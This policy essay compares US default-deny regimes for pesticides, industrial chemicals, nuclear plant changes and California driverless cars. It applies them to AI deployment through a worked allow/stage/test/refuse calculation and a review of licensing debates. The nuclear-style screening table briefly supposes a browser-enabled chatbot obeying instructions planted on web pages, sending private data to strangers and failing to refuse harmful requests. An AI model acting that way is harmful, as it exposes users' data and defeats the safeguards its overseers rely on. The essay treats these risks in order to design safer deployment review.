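A farmer has much less freedom with a pesticide than a doctor has with a medicine. A farmer who sprays a pesticide on a crop that the label doesn't list breaks US federal law, even if he is sure it will work. US rules on industrial chemicals, nuclear plants and driverless cars also restrict uses outside the assessed conditions. These rules differ in what counts as a new use and who decides whether it may start.

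### Pesticides

A company cannot sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it and accepted its label. The federal pesticide act, as FindLaw quotes it, forbids everyone, not just the seller, to use a registered product "in a manner inconsistent with its labeling". EPA's worker safety rules count preparation as use, so a worker who mixes the product without the gloves the label requires has already broken the law.

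A pesticide label works as a list of permitted uses. According to the EPA Environmental Appeals Board's *In re Richard Rogness and Presto-X Company* (1997), people may use a pesticide only on items or commodities that its label affirmatively permits, apart from statutory exceptions. Washington State University's *Pesticide Labels*, part of a guide for potato growers, tells growers to follow the label even where it conflicts with the guide's own advice.

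Section 2(ee) of the act, reproduced in EPA (2008), contains the main exceptions. Suppose an insecticide's label lists apples, aphids and a dose of two litres per hectare. Unless the label rules it out, a grower may use a lower dose, spray less often, target mites instead of aphids, choose a spraying method the label doesn't mention, or mix the product with fertiliser. She may not exceed the dose or use the product on pears. EPA has examined how much residue that dose leaves on apples, and targeting a different pest doesn't change that amount, but EPA may have no such evidence about pears.

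To add pears to the label, the company has to send data to EPA, and the review can take more than a year. Growers don't always have to wait that long, because EPA can grant an emergency exemption during a pest outbreak, states can register an extra use to meet a special local need, and researchers can get experimental permits. The company may never apply for small crops, because sales wouldn't cover the cost of the tests. IR-4, a publicly funded programme, has produced data for such crops since the 1960s, much as the National Eye Institute paid to test bevacizumab.

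It is hard to know how often people break the rule, since much spraying happens on private land. States have the main responsibility for enforcement. *Use Inspections & Follow-Up Enforcement* explains that the section creating the offence gives federal inspectors no right to enter and inspect. In the mid-1990s, unlicensed exterminators sprayed hundreds of homes in Mississippi and other states with methyl parathion, an insecticide meant for farm fields. This use was already illegal, but officials discovered it only after families had been living with the residue. Many families had to move out while crews stripped the contaminated rooms.

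### Industrial chemicals

The rules for industrial chemicals start from the opposite default. A company must notify EPA before it makes a chemical that is new to the US market, but once EPA has reviewed the chemical, other companies can generally put it to any use that EPA hasn't restricted. To restrict a use, EPA issues a significant new use rule, which names the use and requires anyone who wants to start it to notify the agency first.

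EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* explains that the agency must designate each significant new use by rule, rather than case by case, after weighing all relevant factors. These include how much of the chemical companies would make and how the use would change people's exposure to it. For example, a rule might designate any use in consumer products or any factory use without respirators.

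A company must send its notice at least 90 days before it starts the new use. EPA's *Filing a Significant New Use Notice (SNUN) under TSCA* recommends talking to the agency even earlier, to leave time for useful tests. EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2023) says the company may not begin until EPA has reviewed the notice and reached a determination, even if the 90 days have passed. EPA may then prohibit or limit the use. Its reviews of chemicals have often run well past 90 days.

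Many of these rules, including those in EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2025), cover chemicals that are already subject to an EPA order. The order binds only the company that first notified EPA, and the rule extends similar limits to everyone else who makes or processes the chemical. Like the order, an AI developer's contract with one customer doesn't bind anyone who gets a similar model elsewhere.

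EPA also has to act early, because it can't call a use new if companies are already engaged in it. The rules therefore suit uses that nobody currently depends on. In 2024, EPA used one to stop companies from starting or resuming production of 329 PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals, without a review. Companies had not made or used any of them for years, so the rule disrupted no existing business. An AI regulator that waited until many businesses relied on email assistants would face much more resistance to restricting them.

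In the mid-2010s, EPA received about a dozen or fewer significant new use notices a year. The rules may have deterred dangerous uses, or useful ones that weren't worth the paperwork, or companies may have had little interest in the listed uses, but the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plant operators constantly replace pumps, rewrite procedures and update controls. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to approve every change, it would spend most of its time on trivial ones, so a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets operators make many changes without its approval. NRC (1997) calls the rule a "regulatory threshold" and notes that the operator decides whether a change falls below it.

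The regulation, as eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gave it in July 2026, compares each change with the plant's safety analysis report. This document describes the plant's systems and procedures and the analyses showing that they will do their jobs in an accident. The operator works through several steps:

1. It checks whether a more specific rule applies. NEI (1999), a letter from the industry's trade association, gives the example of fire protection, which has its own licence condition.
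2. It checks whether the modification counts as a "change". It does if it affects a design function (a job that the safety analysis relies on, such as delivering cooling water), how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Repainting an office doesn't.
3. It checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence. If so, it needs a licence amendment from the NRC.
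4. It tests the change against eight criteria, and needs an amendment if the change meets any of them.

Four of the criteria concern accidents and malfunctions that the report already covers. The operator needs approval if the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Another two concern types of accidents and results of malfunctions that nobody has evaluated. The operator also needs approval to exceed or alter a design limit on a barrier that contains radioactive material, or to depart from the report's methods for showing that the plant is safe.

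If the operator replaces a cooling pump with a newer one of the same capacity, the change will probably meet none of these criteria. But if the operator gives the pump and its backup new digital controls that run the same software, one bug could stop both at once. If the report assumed that only one would fail at a time, losing both is a malfunction with a different result, and the operator has to ask first.

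A US nuclear plant operator must write down why a change didn't need a licence amendment and send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a summary of such changes at least every two years. It keeps the records of physical changes until the licence ends. A change that passes the operator's own evaluation can go ahead immediately, whereas an amendment has commonly taken many months.

The weakness is that operators decide whether their own changes need approval. In January 2012, a tube in a steam generator leaked at the San Onofre plant in California. The operator had recently installed generators of a new design after concluding that the criteria didn't require a license amendment. Unexpected vibration had worn down many of the tubes, and the plant never reopened. The NRC might have missed the flaw too, but only people who wanted the new generators had considered whether to ask it.

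### Automated driving

The rules for driverless cars are the closest to those an AI agent might need, because the same software can work well on one kind of road and badly on another. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ties each company's permit to an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate properly. These include the area, road types, speeds, weather and time of day.

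The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules adopted in 2026, lists seven changes that need approval in advance. A company must apply before it adds an area, a type of road or a vehicle model, changes the days or hours of operation, or removes a restriction such as "no fog". It must also apply before it changes the level of automation or raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Smaller speed increases don't need an application.

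A software update alone is not on the list, but the DMV can immediately suspend a company for deploying automated functions that it didn't disclose in its application. Google's reassessment trigger is nearly the reverse, since it applies to a more capable model but not to a new setting.

For most changes on the list, the company must update its safety case and test at least 25,000 miles throughout the intended domain. By the 3/n rule, 25,000 independent miles without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about one per 8,300 miles. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so the test miles can reveal only frequent problems, and the company has to address the rest in its safety case. The DMV has 30 business days to tell a company that its application is incomplete, and another 30 after the application is complete to send any corrections.

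The company must also certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside the approved domain. This limit can be built into the car, whereas a pesticide label's ban on spraying pears depends on the farmer following it.

#### Waymo's expansion

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. On November 21, 2025, before the new rules, the DMV approved its expansion into more of Northern and Southern California and its use of a new vehicle, the Ojai. But Waymo couldn't charge passengers for driverless rides there until the California Public Utilities Commission approved an updated passenger safety plan. Waymo applied on January 28, 2026, and got approval on August 14 (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*).

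That took six and a half months, compared with about six weeks for a similar expansion in 2024 and eight weeks in 2025. Part of the delay came from questions the commission's staff asked in May about how Waymo kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and what it did during major disruptions.

San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. The commission's staff replied that they could only check the passenger plan and that the DMV was responsible for road safety. The DMV had approved the expansion two months before the commission's protest period began. Splitting the decision between two agencies lets each concentrate on what it knows, but people can easily take their objections to the wrong agency.

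Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) shows how broad an approved domain can be. Within the mapped area, it includes all road types and speed limits, at all hours and in any rain or fog. It rules out driverless operation only when snow or ice is widespread on the road.

#### Trouble inside the boundary

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026, after cars drove into sections closed for construction. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) counts 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May. Waymo later resumed the service, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

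In November, three Waymo cars entered another active construction closure, on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past police officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from November 11, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo has also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, and told Newsweek that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit near Burlingame (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

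Waymo had permission to drive on freeways, so it was still within its approved domain when this happened. The approval covered all freeways without distinction, but the danger came from a freeway with closed lanes. A default-deny rule can't prevent failures like this if the approved category is much broader than the situations the company has tested well.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that the agency can now limit how many vehicles a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. The DMV used that power to close the freeways to Waymo and leave city streets open. A regulator that can only allow or ban a whole service may hesitate to act.

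### What makes default-deny workable?

Besides forbidding unassessed uses, each of these regimes needs a way to tell people where the boundary is, allow small changes, decide on larger ones, and detect violations.

| Regime | Written boundary | Small changes that need no approval | Who decides on larger ones | How breaches come to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pesticides | The label | Lower doses; new pests on a listed crop | EPA, or states for local needs | State inspections and complaints |
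| Industrial chemicals | A published list of new uses | Any use that isn't listed or otherwise restricted | EPA | Company records and inspections |
| Nuclear plants | The licence and safety analysis report | Changes that meet none of the eight criteria | The NRC | Written evaluations, regular reports and inspectors |
| Driverless cars in California | The operational design domain | Speed increases of up to 15 mph; changes not on the list | The DMV, plus the utilities commission for paid rides | Vehicle data, police and other road users |

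A limit on use has to be clear enough that people who didn't help set it can apply it. California bars heavy driverless trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route to somewhere like a depot or a fuel station. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the agency added a definition of "direct route" to make the rule clear and enforceable. Many AI usage policies would benefit from similar definitions, since each customer now has to decide what words like "high-stakes" cover.

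Screening out minor changes lets reviewers focus on the ones that matter. If a company makes 500 changes a year and ten of them matter, a body that reviews all 500 will make 98% of its decisions about harmless changes. Claude Code's users had the same problem with approval requests. But any screen will miss some important changes, which then go ahead without review, so somebody has to check the screening decisions afterwards. The NRC can do this because operators must keep their reasoning on file.

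A body that decides whether to allow uses outside the assessed conditions needs expertise, legal power and enough staff to answer in a reasonable time. If approval takes so long that applicants give up, the rule is effectively a ban. Emergency exemptions help when waiting could cause serious harm, such as the loss of a grower's crop.

Breaches by driverless cars are relatively easy to detect because the cars record where they have been, and anyone can see one parked across a trolley track. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. Regulators still depend on companies to be honest with them. In 2023, the DMV suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and accused the company of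 withholding part of the video.

AI models fall at both ends of this range. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can log each tool call and switch off an account, much as a robotaxi company can recall its fleet. Once it releases a model for anyone to download, it can see very little of how people use it, just as EPA can see very little of how pesticides are used on private farms.

### A nuclear-style screen for a chatbot that gains a browser

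Suppose a company has tested a text chatbot for dangerous instructions and false statements, and has recorded what it tested and which safeguards it relied on. It now wants to add a browser that can read any website and fill in forms. The table illustrates how change screening might work for this addition, using criteria modelled on the nuclear ones. The answers are judgements that the company would have to support with evidence.

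| Nuclear criterion | Version for the chatbot | Likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known accidents become more frequent | Will it give false information more often? | Unclear; it can look facts up, but may believe bad pages |
| Safety equipment is more likely to malfunction | Will it fail to refuse harmful requests more often? | Probably yes, given the studies of models with tools |
| Known accidents have worse consequences | Can a false belief now do more damage? | Yes; it could buy the wrong ticket |
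| Malfunctions have worse consequences | If it fails to refuse, is the result worse? | Yes; it can act as well as write |
| A new type of accident | Can something happen that the tests never considered? | Yes; it could send private data to a stranger's website |
| A malfunction with a new result | Can a safeguard fail in a way that nobody assessed? | Yes; a filter that reads only its replies would miss what it types into forms |
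| A limit on a barrier is exceeded or altered | Does it cross a limit that the safety argument relied on? | Yes, if the argument relied on having no internet access |
| A different method of evaluation | Would the old way of judging safety no longer work? | Yes; testers would have to score actions as well as answers |

One "yes" is enough to require approval, and this change gets at least six. But a screen that stopped everything would be no better than a ban, so it's worth trying the screen on a smaller change. Suppose the browser can only read the company's own help pages and can't submit anything or follow links to other sites. Strangers can't plant instructions on those pages, and the model has no new way to act. If a short test shows that the model's answers and refusals are no worse than before, the company could reasonably record its reasons and go ahead.

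The florist's email assistant would fail the same screen, because strangers can write to the model and it can write back. A version that only drafts replies to messages she pastes in might pass. This gives developers a reason to offer limited versions of new tools first, since they could release those without waiting for approval.

### Why the boundary is harder to write for a general-purpose model

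The nuclear screen depends on a list of possible accidents, with estimates of how likely many of them are. Power plant engineers have already done this work, so they can judge whether a change causes "more than a minimal increase". Most AI developers haven't. A developer that has never estimated how often its chatbot misleads people can't tell whether giving it a browser makes the problem minimally or substantially worse. The criterion about new types of accident also depends on the list. If the list is short, almost any new use will make possible an accident that isn't on it, and the screen will send almost everything for review.

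Purpose is also harder for software to check than place or speed. A car can measure its position and stop at the edge of its mapped area, and a farmer knows which crop is in his field. A model often can't detect why someone wants a set of CVs ranked, and the person may change the purpose halfway through a conversation.

Broad permissions also cause problems. A permission such as "may use a browser" covers weather, banking and pharmacy sites, just as "all freeways" covered the closed lanes on Highway 101. The developer could divide the web into finer categories, but would have to keep them up to date for millions of sites, many of which serve several purposes.

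A reactor's safety analysis can stay useful for decades because most of the plant stays the same. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a change that passed the screen with one model may not pass with its successor. Keeping a customer on the old model would keep the assessment valid, but the customer would miss any safety improvements in the new one.

Some boundaries for AI are easy to write and enforce. A developer can specify which tools a model may call, which sites it may open, how much it may spend, how long it may run and which actions need a person's approval. Ordinary software can check these limits without interpreting the conversation. They restrict what the model can do directly, but not what people do because of its answers. For example, a florist's AI assistant limited to one mailbox and ten messages a day could still wrongly tell a customer that lilies are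 safe to keep around a cat.

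## How should one choose between refusing, testing first, staging and allowing?

A software company wants to let its assistant read and send email for every customer, but nobody has tested the assistant in that role. The company could refuse, test first, open the feature to a few customers under monitoring, or turn it on for everyone. The best choice depends on how useful the feature is, how likely it is to have a serious flaw, how much damage the flaw would do, and how much it would cost to check for one. A small calculation with invented figures shows how these factors combine.

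### A worked example

Suppose the feature is worth $10,000 a week for 50 weeks, until a new product replaces it. With probability p, it has a flaw, such as sending private messages to strangers, that would cause a $5 million loss if everyone had the feature.

If the company allows the feature now, it gains $500,000 but has a probability p of losing $5 million. On average, allowing is worth $500,000 − $5,000,000p.

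Testing first takes six weeks and costs $50,000. Assume for now that the test is perfect. If it finds a flaw, the company drops the feature and loses only the cost of the test. If it finds none, customers use the feature for the remaining 44 weeks, which is worth $440,000. The average is −50,000 + 440,000(1 − p), or 390,000 − 440,000p.

In a staged release, 10% of customers get the feature for six weeks, which brings $6,000 of benefit, and monitoring costs $20,000. Assume that any flaw appears in that time and harms only those customers, causing a $500,000 loss, and that the company then stops the release. If there is no flaw, everyone gets the feature for the next 44 weeks. The average net benefit in dollars is 6,000 − 20,000 + 440,000(1 − p) − 500,000p, or 426,000 − 940,000p.

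Refusing is worth 0.

| Chance of a flaw | Allow now | Stage | Test first | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $450,000 | $416,600 | $385,600 | Allow |
| 5% | $250,000 | $379,000 | $368,000 | Stage |
| 20% | −$500,000 | $238,000 | $302,000 | Test first |
| 95% | −$4,250,000 | −$467,000 | −$28,000 | Refuse |

Allowing beats staging when 500,000 − 5,000,000p is greater than 426,000 − 940,000p, which means p must be below 74,000/4,060,000, or about 1.8%. Staging beats testing when 500,000p is less than 36,000, which means p must be below 7.2%. Testing is worth more than nothing until p reaches 390,000/440,000, or about 89%. Above that, a flaw is so likely that even a perfect test isn't worth paying for.

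Allowing the feature is better than refusing it when p is below 10%. But at 10%, testing first is worth $346,000, which a company could miss out on if it asked only whether the feature would do more good than harm.

### Changing the assumptions

The thresholds move when the loss changes or when tests and stages miss flaws. The company should refuse above the last threshold in each row.

| What changes | Allow below | Stage up to | Test first up to |
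| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.8% | 7.2% | 89% |
| The loss is $1 million | 16% | 36% | 89% |
| The loss is $50 million | 0.17% | 0.72% | 89% |
| The test misses 10% of flaws | 1.8% | 45% | Never best |
| The stage misses 20% of flaws | 2.3% | 2.7% | 89% |
| The stage misses half of all flaws | 2.4% | Never best | 89% |
| Both miss 10% of flaws | 2.0% | 8.0% | 44% |

If the loss is ten times larger, the first two thresholds are about ten times smaller. The last one stays at 89%, because a perfect test prevents the loss however large it is. If the loss is $500,000 or less, the company should allow the feature at any p, because the benefit would cover the loss even if the flaw were certain.

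A test that misses more than about 9% of flaws is never the best choice here if staging catches every flaw. If a test misses no flaws but raises false alarms on 10% of sound features, staging is better than testing until p reaches about 15%.

A flaw may do its damage during the stage without anyone noticing, and the company then opens the feature to everyone. If this happens with more than about a quarter of flaws, either a perfect test or immediate release is always better than staging. However, the calculation may overstate the harm from staging, because it assumes that a flaw does all its damage to the early users within six weeks. If damage built up evenly over the 50 weeks, the harm during the stage would be only $60,000, and staging would beat testing until p reached 60%.

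The company can also test first and then stage. Suppose p is 20% and the test misses 10% of flaws. Out of 100 such features, 80 are sound and pass, and 2 of the 20 flawed ones also pass. A feature that passes therefore has a 2/82, or 2.4%, chance of a flaw. That is above the 1.8% at which a reliable stage becomes worthwhile, so the company should do both. Staging after a test helps less if testers and monitors tend to miss the same flaws. For example, if neither group checks whether messages went to the right address, the stage adds little.

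### When nobody knows the probability

All four formulas are straight lines in p, so for a single decision only the average estimate of p matters. If two equally credible engineers put the chance of a flaw at 1% and 9%, the company should use 5% and stage. If 4 of the last 80 comparable features had a serious flaw, that record also makes 5% a reasonable starting estimate.

A new kind of use may have no comparable history, and the 3/n rule doesn't work if nobody has tested the use. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, discusses cases in which people can list the bad outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, and suggests that AI may raise this problem. One possible response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcomes are a loss of $4.5 million for allowing, $514,000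 for staging, $50,000 for testing and nothing for refusing, so someone following the rule would refuse.

It would still favour refusing if the feature brought in $90,000 a week. The company would then forgo a test that, if clean, would allow almost $4 million of benefit, to avoid possibly wasting $50,000. That is hard to defend unless a flaw is nearly certain.

Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of what would have been best in hindsight. Testing first is $110,000 worse than allowing the feature if it is sound, and $50,000 worse than refusing it if it is flawed. Each of the other options could leave the company at least $500,000 short of the best choice, so this rule favours testing. But this result assumes a perfect test. If the test can miss a flaw, the possible regret is millions of dollars, and the company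 again needs some idea of how likely a miss is.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The calculation doesn't distinguish losses that the company can repair from losses that it can't. The company can reimburse a customer for a non-refundable ticket, but it can't undo the disclosure of a medical record to a stranger. Some decisions are also irreversible. A company can't recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas it can switch off a feature that runs on its own computers.

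The economists Arrow and Fisher studied this kind of decision in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of wilderness that a developer might build on. If people may later learn how valuable the land is, preserving it has extra value because it keeps both choices open. The OECD describes this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

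Suppose a developer could publish a model for download, with a 60% chance of a $100 million gain to society and a 40% chance of a $100 million loss. Publishing now is worth $20 million on average. Waiting a year would reduce the gain by a tenth. If the developer learns during that year which case it is in, it will publish only if the model is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 90, or $54 million. Waiting is then better than publishing now, even for a developer that isn't averse to risk. If the developer learns nothing, publishing a year late is worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 100, or $14 million. The quasi-option value is the difference between these two values of waiting, $40 million.

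Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it brings information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. This is true of some AI risks. Researchers may find a new attack while a company holds its model back, or a competitor may release a similar feature and have problems with it. But evidence about an email assistant comes largely from its use, so nobody learns much if every company waits. A small stage on the company's own computers can then be better than waiting, because it produces the information and keeps the larger decision reversible.

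Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned the argument into a narrower precautionary principle. When regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For an AI company, that could mean keeping a model on its own servers or retaining the old way of handling email for a year. The company should pay for the option only if it would use it. Refusing can be irreversible too, as when a patient dies before a useful treatment becomes available.

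### Who gains, who loses and who decides

Customers get most of the benefit while outsiders may bear much of the harm, and adding everyone's gains and losses together hides this split. A positive total doesn't make the split fair, although the company could make it fairer by compensating people harmed.

The split also affects what the company will do. Suppose it keeps all the benefit but would have to pay only a tenth of the $5 million. Its own loss would be $500,000, and we have seen that with a loss that small, it should allow the feature at any p. Even a careful company that calculates correctly would therefore allow the feature if it counted only its own share of the damage.

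A manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch has even less reason to wait six weeks. The same manager may also estimate p. If the true chance is 5% and he puts it at 1%, the company will release the feature at once and do $129,000 worse on average than if it had staged it. Winter and Bullock (2026) generally favour a light approach to regulation, but in *Radical Optionality* they accept that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety and that markets handle harm to outsiders poorly. An outside reviewer with good information could correct some of this, as could full liability if the company can afford to pay damages.

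### The case for "unlawful until justified"

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose that high-risk AI should be unlawful until its provider has shown a public authority, before release, that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They had already set out this "presumption of unlawfulness" in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022). Their licence would be stricter than the EU AI Act, under which most providers assess themselves.

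Malgieri and Pasquale argue, in part, that penalties after the event don't deter large companies, which treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. The calculation supports them, since a company that expects to pay $200,000 after causing $5 million of damage won't change its decision because of the fine. A large enough fine could change it, but only if the authority can detect the damage and prove who caused it. Malgieri and Pasquale doubt that underfunded regulators can do this reliably with opaque systems, and they think some wrongs are too serious for compensation to put right.

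Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that a late ban can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, an app that offers an AI companion, and then against ChatGPT. They supported both decisions, but say many users suffered distress because they had come to depend on the products. The worked example left out this harm, since it assumed that stopping a feature had no downside for the company. The harm also favors staging, because fewer people depend on a feature that only a tenth of customers have.

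Critics say default-permit makes the public test subjects. Malgieri and Pasquale draw the same comparison, and want AI that classifies or manipulates people to face review and limits similar to those for research on human subjects. The comparison is fair in one important respect, since a researcher normally needs both ethical approval and the participants' consent, while a company that turns on an untested feature may learn about its faults from the public without either. A staged release also uses people to find faults, but fewer of them, and the company can ask for volunteers. Getting consent from everyone those volunteers email is harder, so the company could start with messages between colleagues who have all agreed to take part.

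Malgieri and Pasquale would license each purpose separately. An authority might permit face recognition for finding terrorists but not for fining speeding drivers, even if the software were identical. This suits general-purpose models better than a single approval would. But it would require many decisions, and they concede that their system may seem unworkable while companies of every size are adopting AI. They would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, such as systems that affect more than a million people. They recognise that size is an imperfect guide, since a start-up that scores students can do serious harm.

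They also suggest that older uses might be "grandfathered", or treated as already licensed. That would avoid shutting down services people rely on, but those services may be just as untested as the new ones. Grandfathering would also protect established companies from new competitors, who would have to apply. It would be better to give older uses a deadline for producing evidence than to exempt them permanently.

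### The case for permissionless innovation

Thierer (2016) argues for the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation*. He wants governments to start from "innovation allowed" and to make anyone who favours a restriction prove that it is necessary. He argues that people learn by trial and error and usually adapt to new technology better than its critics expect. He also argues that a government that plans for every worst case will prevent the best outcomes too.

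For many uses, the calculation supports his view. When the possible loss is small, the company should go ahead however likely a flaw is. A fixed assessment cost also falls hardest on small projects, so a strict default-deny rule can block useful work even when the authority never refuses anyone. If the email feature brought in only $1,000 a week, the 44 weeks after a clean test would be worth $44,000, less than the $50,000 test. Nobody would pay for the test, and the feature would never appear, even if it were almost certainly safe.

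Thierer accepts that governments should restrict uranium and bazookas, and he thinks precaution can make sense when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. If he means all five conditions to apply together, the first is too strict. If a flaw would cause a $50 million loss, the company in the example should no longer allow the feature outright once the chance of a flaw passes 0.17%, which is far from highly probable. In the accompanying text, he writes instead of a "threat" of catastrophic harm, which is easier to defend. Requiring the harm to be immediate would also exclude cases like the heart damage from fenfluramine, which took time to appear.

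Thierer's rule on the burden of proof matters most when there is no evidence. Whoever has to prove something about an untested use will usually fail at first, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden. Under his default, the people who might be harmed have to show that a company's product is dangerous, although the company has the model, the records and the money to test it. He wants a cost-benefit analysis before any restriction, but someone has to estimate p for that analysis.

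Thierer (2025) told a US House subcommittee in September 2025 that America's approach was "try-first" and Europe's "regulate-first". He said European rules treat entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent". He urged Congress to stop states from regulating frontier models (the most capable ones) and from requiring audits or impact assessments to prevent discrimination by AI, but to let them punish harmful uses afterwards. His "try-first" default would still include a federal body to oversee the safety and security of frontier models.

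Punishing harm afterwards works well when the victim can see what happened. If a florist's AI assistant orders 500 roses instead of 50, the florist knows whom to complain to. But a job applicant rejected by a biased system usually can't see how it treated other applicants. Audits can find such patterns, so removing audits weakens the later enforcement that Thierer relies on.

### The 2026 argument over approval before release

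In April 2026, the White House began discussing licensing because Anthropic's model Mythos could find and exploit software flaws. Lawfare reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called for companies to prove a model safe before release, as they do with new drugs. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, the legal scholar Lyons (2026) replied that mandatory vetting would add little security and significantly harm innovation and competition.

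The executive order of June 2 stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interpreted this as a sign that supporters of faster AI development still had the upper hand. Yet on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos, and according to Lawfare the government then shut down public access to the model entirely. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that the administration's steps amount to a licensing system in practice. If so, the system has a serious drawback compared with an ordinary licence, because companies can't prepare evidence for a standard that nobody has published.

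*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that no federal law governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI systems.

Approval of a whole model would also leave most questions about its uses open. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Encode that government approval before release would create "a false sense of security", because laboratory tests can cover only so much of what people do with a general-purpose technology. He is right that such tests are limited, but passing the test that missed 10% of flaws still reduced the chance of a flaw from 20% to 2.4%. The danger is that people treat 2.4% as zero and stop monitoring. A licence could prevent this by requiring a staged release and reports of harm.

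In *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, a debate Shapira hosted, the physicist Max Tegmark argued for an FDA equivalent for AI. The policy analyst Dean Ball doubted that the leading companies would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government. He may well be right, since such a disaster would harm the companies too. His argument is much less reassuring about a flaw that would harm other people rather than the company, or one that the company hasn't noticed.

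Winter and Bullock propose a middle course, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on the staff, legal powers and information they would need to regulate well later. They argue that competent institutions take years to set up, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late. This applies the idea of quasi-option value to governments, and it makes sense for risks that nobody yet understands. But it leaves most new uses permitted in the meantime. Winter and Bullock warn that regulations are hard to undo, but permissions also become hard to undo once businesses depend on them.

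### The risks of refusing

Often every option carries some risk, so precaution can't simply mean choosing the safe one. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Long trials protect patients from bad drugs but delay their access to good ones. A ban on nuclear power avoids the risk of an accident but may lead a country to burn more coal. He suggests that people overlook such downsides partly because they feel a loss more keenly than a gain they never received.

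This objection is decisive against a rule that forbids anything with a possible risk. It is weaker against default-deny for a particular use, because people can follow that rule by keeping the present arrangement until someone has assessed the new one. Whether that is wise depends on the present arrangement, which may be good enough for handling a florist's email but not for a patient with no other treatment.

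In the worked example, refusing had a value of 0, which assumes that the present arrangement does no harm. Suppose instead that tired employees misdirect messages, and that the assistant would prevent $6,000 of this harm each week, raising its weekly benefit to $16,000. The company should then allow the assistant if the chance of a flaw is at most 2.8%, rather than 1.8%, and stage it if the chance is between 2.8% and 7.9%. Even with this correction, a possible loss of $5 million calls for caution at quite low probabilities.

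#### Less careful suppliers

Refusing can also send customers to a less careful supplier. Suppose the company's own feature has a 5% chance of a flaw and the supplier's version has a 20% chance. A flaw in either would cause $5 million in damage if all the customers used it, and proportionally less if fewer did. If the company allows the feature, the expected damage is 5% of $5 million, or $250,000. If it refuses and half its customers switch, the expected damage is half of 20% of $5 million, or $500,000. Refusing does more expected harm than allowing once more than a quarter of customers switch.

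If fewer than a quarter of customers would leave, refusing still reduces the damage, so a company that uses this argument should have some evidence about how many would. Many would probably wait six weeks for a test. The objection is also weaker against a law than against one company's policy, because a law can bind other suppliers in the same market, though not all of them. Winter and Bullock warn that restrictions in democracies may not reduce the risk of catastrophe if authoritarian states continue their research, but their argument concerns the development of powerful models. A florist who wants an email assistant is more likely to turn to a free model she can download, which a regulator has little control over.

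#### Matching the response to the evidence

Sunstein accepts a weaker form of precaution, in which governments don't wait for certainty and respond more strongly as evidence grows. Weak evidence of harm might justify further research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. This works if someone is collecting the evidence. With an untested use, the evidence may be weak only because nobody has looked, so a weak response could become permanent. A time limit is one way to prevent that.

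### Can a default expire?

A ban can be set to expire if the authority doesn't answer an application within a fixed time, say 90 days. This protects applicants from endless delay and gives the authority a reason to concentrate on the applications that matter. But if the authority is short of staff, a dangerous use could start because nobody had read the file. For uses with large possible losses, a missed deadline could allow only a small stage of use instead of granting full permission.

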